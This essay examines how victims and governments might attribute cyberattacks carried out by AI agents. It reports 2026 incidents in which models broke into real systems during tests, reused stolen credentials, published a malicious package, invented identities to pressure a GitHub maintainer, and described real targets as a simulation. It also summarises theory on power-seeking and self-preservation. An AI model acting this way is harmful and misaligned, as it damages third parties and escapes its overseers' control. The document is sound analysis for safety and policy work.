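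Victimology would not have helped this company. If its staff had noticed the theft and asked who wanted their users' data, they could have named several plausible suspects, such as a competitor or a criminal who sells stolen records. The deleted records might have made them suspect sabotage or a disgruntled employee. They could not have worked out from the company's business that somebody writing a test had picked the same name.

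In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure, though it had not known the company existed when it uploaded the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which shows that an automatic check can stop part of an attack without anyone asking who is responsible.

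In the remaining incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and used basic techniques to break into one company's web application. Caltagirone and colleagues would call both this company and the 15 systems that installed the package victims of opportunity.

Anthropic's July post gives two versions of how many of the three organisations had noticed the activity. In its account of the investigation, Anthropic writes that the two organisations it had reached had not detected the activity, and that it was still trying to reach the third. Near the end of the post, it writes more broadly that "the affected organizations" had not detected it. The narrower statement is safer because Anthropic, though it had received no complaint from the third organisation, could not know what that organisation had noticed without speaking to it.

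Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's first search had missed some runs with internet access, and in one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. In its post of 9 September, Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but they may or may not have already noticed the break-in. Across all four incidents, at least two victims had noticed nothing, and it is uncertain whether the others had noticed anything.

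Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out milder cases, and Anthropic relied on its own model for the review.

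METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins independently. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is about how the company uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

### The Medicare statistics portal

A case in Australia closely resembles that of the freight company's agent. An OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, seems not to have noticed.

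Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. In Australian eastern time, the main events were:

- **19 June, between about 4 and 5 am:** the agent gets into the portal and copies public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of what the company calls billions of test and training runs.
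- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** staff begin checking whether the flaw that OpenAI described is real.
- **15 September:** they confirm that it is.

The prime minister's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the break-in to 18 June. This is consistent with the later Australian date, because it was still 18 June in California, where OpenAI is based.

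Services Australia learned of the break-in and who was responsible from the same email, so it never had to look for suspects. Its staff could check part of this by testing the flaw, but they depended on OpenAI, which offered to provide evidence, for the identity of the intruder.

Whether this was a hack is debatable. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that researchers called it the first autonomous hack of a government website. But according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. This goes well beyond opening a page that the agency had left public, so "hack" seems a fair description in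 the ordinary sense. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

In the Australian case, the developer identified the source through its own review, and police played no part. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Court orders, searches and confessions had solved several of the earlier cases with human attackers.

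By September, OpenAI's agents had accessed at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal, according to Infobae. One target was a research database at the New South Wales office for crime statistics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had notified the state government of that incident within 48 hours. He said it could do so because it now monitored its models during tests and received an alert if they used the internet unexpectedly. At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

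In November the government accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, including one that would require AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. This would shorten the delay between finding an incident and reporting it, which was about four weeks in the Medicare case. It would not directly speed up detection, which took OpenAI nearly eight weeks in that case.

### A British test and a GitHub project

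The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caught its own agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident Report*. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

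One target was a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a joint review by AISI and Anthropic, published on 23 October. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to the project and invented several identities to press its maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

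The invented identities are a real example of an AI agent creating false evidence about who it is. A maintainer who believed in them would have thought several impatient programmers were involved. A more suspicious maintainer would probably have guessed that one person was using several accounts, since people do this. Without AISI's records, it would have been hard for either to work out that an AI agent was responsible.

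Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who noticed first, and how long it took

Hugging Face stands out because there the victim noticed before the developer did.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the developer or tester knew | When the victim learned the source |
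|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 9–13 July | The victim | 7 days after the last recorded action | The same day as OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April | The developer, as far as is known | Three to four months for the earliest | From 27 July, 3 days after Anthropic found them |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | The developer, as far as is known | About 7 months | By 9 September |
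| Medicare portal, 19 June | The developer | Nearly 8 weeks | 12 weeks after the break-in |
| GitHub project, July | The tester, as far as is known | Unclear | Unclear |

The incidents were discovered in almost the reverse of the order in which they happened, partly because the first discovery led to others. The Hugging Face break-in was among the last to happen but the first to be identified, and the January break-in was among the last to be identified. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of old records three weeks after that announcement. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, several of the other break-ins might still be unknown.

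Once developers looked, they found the source fairly easily. Anthropic needed two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to four months. Most of the delay came before anyone had a reason to look. The Medicare case was an exception, because OpenAI also waited about four weeks before telling the victim.

### Did anyone blame a state or a criminal group?

In the public accounts of these cases, no victim blamed a particular state or criminal group. Delangue came closest with his remark about "initiating humans", which assumed the wrong kind of suspect but did not identify anyone.

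An analyst could have used plenty of political context. Forlini describes American anxiety about Chinese AI that summer, when a Chinese company had just released a powerful open-source model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, connected the attack on Hugging Face to that debate. But in the remarks Forlini quotes, he complained that restrictions on American models had impaired the defence, and he did not suggest that China was the attacker. In August, Schneier imagined that the model had come from a Chinese company and wrote that "This would be an international crisis". He was discussing how governments would react to a known source, so this is not an example of anyone suspecting the wrong one.

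Most of the 2026 victims whose reactions are known did not notice the break-in, so it made no difference whether they would have reasoned well about motive. Hugging Face noticed but did not know who was responsible. Both failures are simpler than the three mistakes that the port's analyst might make (blaming the neighbour, finding no suspect or dismissing the event as a fault), all of which assume that she has noticed something.

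Hugging Face's failure was the milder one. Its investigators said what they knew about the attacker and left the rest open, so they could easily accept the answer. They also waited only four days after their notice for OpenAI to give it. It's unclear whether they would have been as patient after several months, or with a government asking for a name.

The cases are therefore a poor test of motive-based attribution. Hugging Face is a commercial platform with no obvious foreign enemy, so the political context gave it little reason to suspect one state over another. Services Australia would have been a better test if its staff had discovered the breach themselves. They might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group if they had found that somebody had copied unpublished government health data at four in the morning. But they learned who was responsible when they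 learned of the breach, so nobody knows whom they would have suspected.

### What the public record could be missing

Nearly all of these incidents are public because a developer or tester searched its own records and chose to report what it found. If a ministry noticed an AI agent's break-in and blamed a rival state, and no developer ever recognised the agent as its own, the public record would show an ordinary state attack. Heuer advised analysts to consider whether they would expect to see the evidence that is missing. Here they mostly would not, so the lack of known false accusations is little reassurance. They also would mostly not expect to see cases where a victim privately suspected a state and dropped the idea when the developer called.

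These agents may also have been identified faster than others would be. Most were in tests or training, where developers keep detailed transcripts. A freight company that runs an agent to forecast delays may keep far fewer records and have no reason to read them. If the agent uses an open-weight model on the company's own computers, the model's developer has no record of what the agent did.

Developers also have an interest in how people understand these events, and their first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written, and described the behaviour as more seriously misaligned. Axios reports that OpenAI later acknowledged early signals that could have led it to respond sooner. The Hugging Face case is the best supported,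 because the victim's records confirm the developer's. In the Medicare case, the victim has confirmed that the flaw existed.

There are also too few incidents to calculate how often victims notice, and most of them involve just two developers. Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic searched its own records for this kind of incident and overlooked the one from January.

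## Would governments blame a rival state, and what would that mistake cost?

No publicly known case from 2026 involved a government that discovered an AI agent's attack by itself and had to decide within days which country, if any, to hold responsible. Evidence about how a government would respond comes mostly from crisis exercises, formal models, and past government responses to human attackers.

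### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has come closest to testing this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND designed the exercise to take two hours and require no preparation.

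The table of participants lists 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. All eleven players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while the third run had only one official and eleven analysts.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to advise the president on whom to blame and how to respond.

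The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

In all four runs, players discussed who was most likely to have done it. Their advice depended heavily on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
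|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against an AI agent. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore rule out that cooperation in the second. Conversely, a government that wrongly blamed an AI agent might invite its real attacker to help run the defence.

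The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, and they wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. So even a player who doubted that China was responsible might have had a reason to move forces towards China, which could easily have taken the move as an accusation.

The players identified some "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China in advance for discussing a rogue AI agent.

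### What the players' answers leave open

Smith and colleagues worked from notes of the discussions and did not count how many players suspected China, terrorists or an AI system. The exercise therefore cannot show that officials would usually blame a rival state. One of the main questions was whether China was involved at all, so China was clearly a prominent suspect, but some players may have asked this to rule China out.

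The AI agents were guilty because the designers had made them the culprits in the plot. The players had hints that real officials would lack. They had joined a series of exercises about AI crises, and in the summary of the first turn the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". They were probably quicker to think of an AI system than real officials would be. But they also knew that nobody would suffer if they accused the wrong country, which may have made them bolder.

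The designers made small changes between runs, so differences between the groups would be hard to interpret. They also revealed the attacker's identity after one week, apparently beyond doubt. A real government might take months to learn it, or never learn it.

The conflict between the responses is better supported because it doesn't depend on how many players suspected each culprit, but it does depend on the culprit being a global threat that China could help contain. If an agent had broken into one database and stopped, the United States would have needed China's help much less and been harmed less by making a false accusation.

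### Other exercises

Later exercises add little evidence on whether governments would blame a rival state. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty players acted as cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The players knew from the scenario that criminals were responsible, so they had no reason to accuse a foreign state.

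Even so, the players lost time debating what they were facing, because they had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. Officials who did not know the culprit would presumably have faced both problems while also having to work out who was to blame.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that the Canadian government and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people considered possible futures for AI, including one in which humans lose control of a superintelligent system. They discussed how to reduce the risk of unintended escalation between states, but the scenarios concern how advanced AI might be in 2030 rather than an attack by an unknown culprit.

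The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 discussion among about 50 specialists, who expected AI agents to create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. One of the resulting policy options is to include attacks by AI agents in government crisis exercises.

### How a bad reputation draws blame

Formal models can't predict what a particular government will do, but they make it easier to see why one suspect attracts more blame than another. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a government, the defender, that faces several potential attackers:

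1. At most one potential attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain.
2. The defender sees some evidence, such as which systems were hit, where the servers were and how the code was written. The evidence may point to the right attacker, the wrong one or nobody.
3. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whether to retaliate against any of them.

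The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm is seeing an attack when there was none, a detection failure is missing a real one, and misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. Baliga and colleagues give an example of a false alarm, an apparent Russian attempt to get into the Democratic Party's voter database before the 2018 American elections. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Most of the AI agents in 2026 were also taking part in a security test.

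If there are no false alarms, the defender in step 3 makes the same Bayes' rule calculation as the radar analyst. A suspect's reputation affects the result through its prior, which is proportional to how likely the suspect is to attack when it has the opportunity.

Suppose states A and B are the only suspects in an attack, the evidence fits both equally well, and each attacks 20 per cent of the time when it can. Each is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking 60 per cent of the time, the defender's suspicion of A rises to 75 per cent and of B falls to 25 per cent, even though the evidence from the attack has not changed.

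The defender then compares the benefit of retaliating with the cost of hitting an innocent country. Baliga and colleagues set that cost at 1, so the defender retaliates only if the benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. For B, that probability has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. B can now "hide behind" A's aggressiveness, as Baliga and colleagues put it. It is less likely to suffer retaliation for any attack it makes, so it has more reason to attack.

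This feedback has a limit, because blame depends on how aggressive the suspects are relative to one another. If A and B both became twice as aggressive, each would look as guilty as before.

An attacker can also hide deliberately. Baliga and colleagues extend the model to false flags and find that attackers are more likely to imitate states that are aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. They mention Russian hackers' use of Iranian tools in the Middle East and the imitation of North Korea at the Winter Olympics.

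In the model, a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should direct extra threats at the states that threats are most likely to deter, which are not necessarily the most aggressive ones.

In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine that somebody has stolen the plans for a new fighter jet. The theft appears to have come from China, but other attackers could easily have created that impression. The researchers recommend restraint when an attack's origin is unclear. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that a narrow focus on China and Russia could lead to retaliation against the wrong party and a catastrophic conflict.

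### Putting an AI system into the model

Baliga and colleagues wrote about states and human hackers, so applying their model to an AI system is an inference. The defender's half of the model is easy to apply. If the freight company's agent took B's place in the example, with the same 20 per cent chance of attacking, the defender would still be 75 per cent sure that State A was guilty. The agent would benefit from A's reputation without trying to hide or knowing that A existed.

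The model's account of attackers, who weigh what they could gain against the risk of retaliation, does not fit AI agents well. A defender's threat against a foreign government would probably not deter an agent looking for shipping data. The threat might still influence the agent's developer, who could restrict what it does.

Once governments know that AI agents sometimes break in without orders, however, they suspect each state a little less after any given attack. A state could then hide behind the agents, just as B hides behind A.

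The model also assumes that the defender knows who all the potential attackers are and roughly how aggressive each one is. The radar analyst in the earlier example lacked that knowledge, and the retaliation rule shows what her mistake could lead to. Suppose the benefit of retaliating against State A is one-fifth of the cost of hitting it wrongly. The rule then calls for retaliation if State A is more than 80 per cent likely to be guilty.

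The analyst's 86 per cent for State A is high enough to justify retaliation under the rule, but the 66 and 33 per cent she got after adding an AI system to her list are too low. A minister who followed the rule perfectly would therefore retaliate only if the analyst had not thought of the AI system. If the harm from a mistake were 20 times the benefit of retaliating correctly, the minister would need more than 95 per cent certainty and would hold back in all three cases. A government that takes the harm from error seriously is therefore partly protected even when its list of suspects is incomplete.

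### When blaming someone pays

A government may publicly accuse a state without responding militarily, or decide it is better to say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a victim. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it.

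A victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gains g. If the attacker is not vulnerable, an uninformed victim pays a cost C, perhaps because it looks weak or because the attacker hits back. Saying nothing has its own cost, n, such as public anger at a government that seems to be doing nothing. If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, an uninformed victim should blame it when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

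Suppose that C is 10, g is 4 and n is 2. The victim government should assign blame if it is more than 57 per cent confident that blame would hurt the attacker. If public anger raises n to 6, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. The government then has a reason to assign blame with much less confidence, even though the evidence hasn't improved. After an attack that killed 26 people, staying silent would presumably be very damaging for the government.

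The formula concerns whether blame would hurt the accused state, not whether that state is guilty. Edwards and colleagues assume that the victim does not knowingly accuse an innocent state, but they do consider honest mistakes. If a third party or an accident causes harm and the victim believes its rival was responsible, the victim will blame the rival under the same conditions as for a real attack. The rival will see this as an unprovoked accusation or attack. Under some conditions it will strike back, and two states that had been at peace will be in conflict. Edwards and colleagues had human third parties in mind, but an AI agent acting without orders could start the same sequence.

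### Whom do people hold responsible?

Public anger matters in this model, so we need to know whom the public would be angry with. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about invented cases in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. In the first experiment, a user told the system to make money, and the system chose on its own to hack the accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

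A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI (87 to 47). When the AI had chosen the method, or both the goal and the method, they blamed the AI more (about 73 to 50). People therefore seem to blame an AI less when it is used as a tool than when it commits a crime nobody ordered.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had failed to test the system's security. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causes of the harm to about the same degree, and they held the user less responsible than when the story had no developer. They gave the AI significantly more of the blame.

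Every participant in these experiments read a clear account of who had done what, so the experiments tested how people assign blame, not how they identify an attacker. None of the stories involved an unknown attacker or a hostile state. The results suggest that the public could accept an AI system as the culprit if somebody established that it was. But if its developer were in a rival country, people might hold that country responsible too, a possibility the experiments did not test.

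### Why a government might wait

The opposing view is that governments are more cautious than these models and scenarios suggest. They often wait or say nothing, and they rarely retaliate on motive alone. Edwards and colleagues call the United States "surprisingly restrained" about cyberattacks and give several examples, including the theft of personal information about 21.5 million federal employees, which they attribute to China. In 2014 the United States publicly blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures but imposed largely symbolic sanctions.

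One of their examples supports caution, though they may not have intended it to. In 2017, they still listed "the Russian data theft from JP Morgan Chase" among the attacks that had drawn no public retaliation, although American prosecutors had already blamed the breach on fraudsters. If the United States had retaliated against the Russian government in 2014, it would probably have punished the wrong party.

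Solar Sunrise is a more ambiguous case because accounts differ on how seriously the United States suspected Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that it first blamed Iraq and even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, while the deputy defence secretary recalled that officials soon suspected ordinary hackers. In both accounts, investigators identified the teenagers responsible before the United States retaliated against Iraq.

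Some other well-known cases of restraint are weaker evidence. Syria stayed silent after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction there, and Japan did not directly accuse China when China cut off rare earth exports to pressure it. Edwards and colleagues explain that both governments probably knew who was responsible but had no good response, so their restraint does not show that governments wait until they are certain. A powerful country with many possible responses might behave differently.

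Restraint is also easier when an attack is mild. Edwards and colleagues say that tolerating an attack is most likely to be rational when it does relatively little harm and the victim has no appropriate response. The record of restraint comes mostly from thefts, and the attack in the RAND exercise was much more destructive. Some governments have also threatened or used military force. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers.

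A government would probably suspect a hostile state early on, especially during a political crisis. It would be much less likely to retaliate without technical or intelligence evidence, unless people had died or it expected another attack within days.

### The price of accusing the wrong state

The harm from a mistake depends on how far the government goes. If officials suspect a rival privately and keep investigating, they may lose only time. That delay could still be harmful if the agent is spreading, as it was in the RAND exercise. Investigators looking for a foreign intelligence service may also be slow to ask AI companies to search their records, and such searches revealed most of the 2026 incidents.

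A mistaken public accusation would be hard to undo. The accused government's denial would carry little weight, because a guilty government would deny it too. The accused state might also stop sharing information about its own networks, which could contain traces of the AI agent behind the attack. If the accuser had to withdraw the claim, other countries might doubt its next accusation, even a correct one.

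Sanctions or military action would directly harm an innocent country and risk retaliation, without stopping the AI agent. If the agent happened to finish its task around the same time, the accusing government might think for a while that its response had worked.

A government could also make the narrower accusation that a rival failed to control an AI company on its territory, without claiming that the rival ordered an attack. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar case from 2008, when a militant group fired rockets at Israel from Gaza and Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for any such attack. Hamas may not have ordered the rockets, but it could restrain the group. In the AI case, the accusing government would need evidence that the agent came from that company and that the rival's government could have prevented the attack, but it would not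 need to show that the rival had a motive.

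## Can analysts work from an AI system's goals instead?

Analysts who distrust human motives as a guide to AI systems could work from the systems' own goals instead. An AI agent serves no country and holds no grudges, but it usually acts towards some goal. An analyst who knew which goals AI systems tend to have could look for signs of them in the logs. She could try to work out which goals nearly any AI system would have, or infer one intruder's goal from its actions.

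### Goals that nearly any AI system might share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the first approach in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their designers built them for. His example is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these would all help it play more and better chess.

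An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that a few instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

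The thesis predicts that an AI system breaking into computers will go after computing power, credentials for other systems, money, and perhaps somewhere to keep running if its operator switches it off. An analyst could check for all of these without knowing the system's final goal.

One of the 2026 incidents fits the prediction well. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload its malicious package to PyPI, and it needed a phone number to register one. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. An analyst who saw only the search for cryptocurrency would probably have suspected a fraudster. She could have inferred from the thesis that an AI system might also seek money, but not that this one was seeking it to pay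 for a phone number.

Philosophers have also questioned the thesis itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

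A small example illustrates the bias towards keeping options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three. If nobody knows which of the four outcomes an agent likes best, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is behind the second door. A password that opens many systems is a little like the second door, so Gallow's result supports the prediction about credentials, but only weakly, because stealing a password can also get an agent noticed and shut down, which would leave it with fewer options.

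Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He concludes that the claim has some truth but may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, an observer can't always say which of its options would give it more power. An agent that needs shipping data would gain more from a login to the port's network than from $10,000, but an agent that needs to rent computers would gain much more from the money. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and none of the 2026 agents had such a chance.

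Gallow and Tarsney wrote about catastrophic risks from AI, where the question is whether an AI system would seek power at all. Attribution raises a further difficulty, because human intruders want the same things a power-seeking AI system would. Criminals steal money and hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and almost everyone who breaks into a network looks for credentials. A competent spy would also have taken the credentials that OpenAI says its agents took during the attack on Hugging Face, which were for the company's private network, cloud services, code repositories and internal messaging.

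If 90 per cent of criminals and 90 per cent of AI agents acting without orders steal credentials, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the theft does not change the odds that the attacker was one rather than the other. Instrumental convergence may therefore be true but of little use for attribution. Analysts can use it mainly as a reminder that a theft of money or computing power does not rule out an AI system.

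What the intruder does with the resource may be more informative. A criminal who finds cryptocurrency will usually take as much as possible, while an agent that needs a phone number may take only enough to buy one. But this difference comes from the agent's particular goal, so the analyst has to find out what that goal was.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes how people might infer a goal from actions. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run this in reverse, by asking which goals would have made the observed actions a good plan:

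P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is Bayes' rule again, with goals in place of suspects. The radar analyst estimated her likelihoods from experience, while an observer using inverse planning calculates them from a model of a roughly rational agent, which usually takes short routes to its goal and occasionally long ones.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes and asking where it was heading. Their models predicted people's answers well, and those that allowed for changing or intermediate goals generally did better than one that assumed a single fixed goal.

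A variation on the port case shows the method at work. The intruder has reached a machine from which it can open three servers, which hold the cargo manifests, the berth timetable and the payroll. The analyst considers three goals and gives each a prior of one-third:

- finding out which ships carry weapons, which requires the manifests
- forecasting delays, which requires the manifests and the timetable
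- stealing wages, which requires the payroll

She assumes that opening an unnecessary server adds two steps to a route, and that each extra step makes an intruder half as likely to choose it. An intruder is therefore a quarter as likely to open an unnecessary server first as a useful one. An intruder looking for weapons shipments would open the manifests first with probability 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or 0.67. The forecaster could start equally well with the manifests or the timetable, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 1 + ¼), or 0.44.

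The intruder opens the manifests. It can then leave, open the timetable or open the payroll. The analyst treats leaving too early as another two-step mistake. The intruder opens the timetable.

| Goal | Likelihood of opening the manifests first | Likelihood of opening the timetable next | Probability after the first action | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find weapons shipments | 0.67 | 0.17 | 52% | 26% |
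| Forecast delays | 0.44 | 0.67 | 35% | 68% |
| Steal wages | 0.17 | 0.17 | 13% | 6% |

Espionage is the leading explanation after the first action, but forecasting replaces it after the second, because a spy who already had the manifests would have had little reason to look at the timetable. The analyst reached this conclusion without asking which country would benefit or what was happening politically. She needed a fairly detailed record of what the intruder opened and in what order, and an idea of what else it could have done.

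She also needed forecasting on her list. A fourth goal, finding out when the ships carrying weapons will dock, would also require both the manifests and the timetable, so it would make the same actions as likely as forecasting does. If she adds this goal and gives all four equal priors, it ties with forecasting at about 41 per cent each, and the two espionage goals, including the new one, total 56 per cent. Recording more visits to these servers would not break the tie, because a spy with the new goal and a forecaster would visit the same ones.

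### Why many goals fit the same actions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed how general this problem is in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They considered an observer who sees an agent behave in the best possible way and wants to recover its reward function, a rule that says how much each situation is worth to the agent. A reward function fits if no other action would ever have served the agent better:

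Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every alternative action a

Here a* is the action the agent took in that situation, and Q is the total reward it can expect after taking an action. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero for everything. With that function, both sides are always zero, so the condition holds whatever the agent does.

Ng and Russell deal with this by favouring reward functions that are simple and that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the observer rather than the data. An analyst does something similar when she prefers "it wanted the manifests" to "it wanted nothing and opened files at random".

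Ng and Russell assumed that the agent never makes mistakes. Real intruders do, and so an observer has to infer both what an intruder wanted and how well it pursued it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this harder problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Several absurd combinations reproduce any behaviour perfectly:

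- The agent is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what it did, including every failed login.
- The agent has no preferences and simply behaves this way.
- The agent is perfectly irrational and wanted the opposite of everything it achieved.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot rule out these absurd combinations as too complicated, because they are about as simple as the simplest ones that fit the agent's behavior. This is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. To get any further, the observer has to assume something about how the agent's goals lead to its actions.

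Analysts routinely assume that human attackers dislike failing and know roughly what they are doing. These assumptions are mostly right because analysts are human too. The same habit leads to mirror-imaging when an attacker's outlook differs from the analyst's, and an AI agent's may differ greatly.

Claude Mythos 5 is an example of the ambiguity. It attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. It may have been unwilling to harm anyone but mistaken about where it was, or it may have cared little about harm and used the simulation as an excuse. The logs fit both explanations. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a commentary on the incidents, suggests that current AI systems often "rationalize" their behaviour by adopting convenient beliefs.

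Anthropic restarted the model from particular points in the record and changed the evidence in front of it. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, in a similar test, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognised as real, became significantly less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

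These experiments suggest that the two models attacked for somewhat different reasons, which nobody could have learned from the victims' logs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even these experiments support a conclusion only if we also make assumptions about how a model's beliefs affect its actions, though those assumptions seem reasonable here. A victim can't restart the intruder and try again, so only someone who has the model can gather this kind of evidence.

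### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

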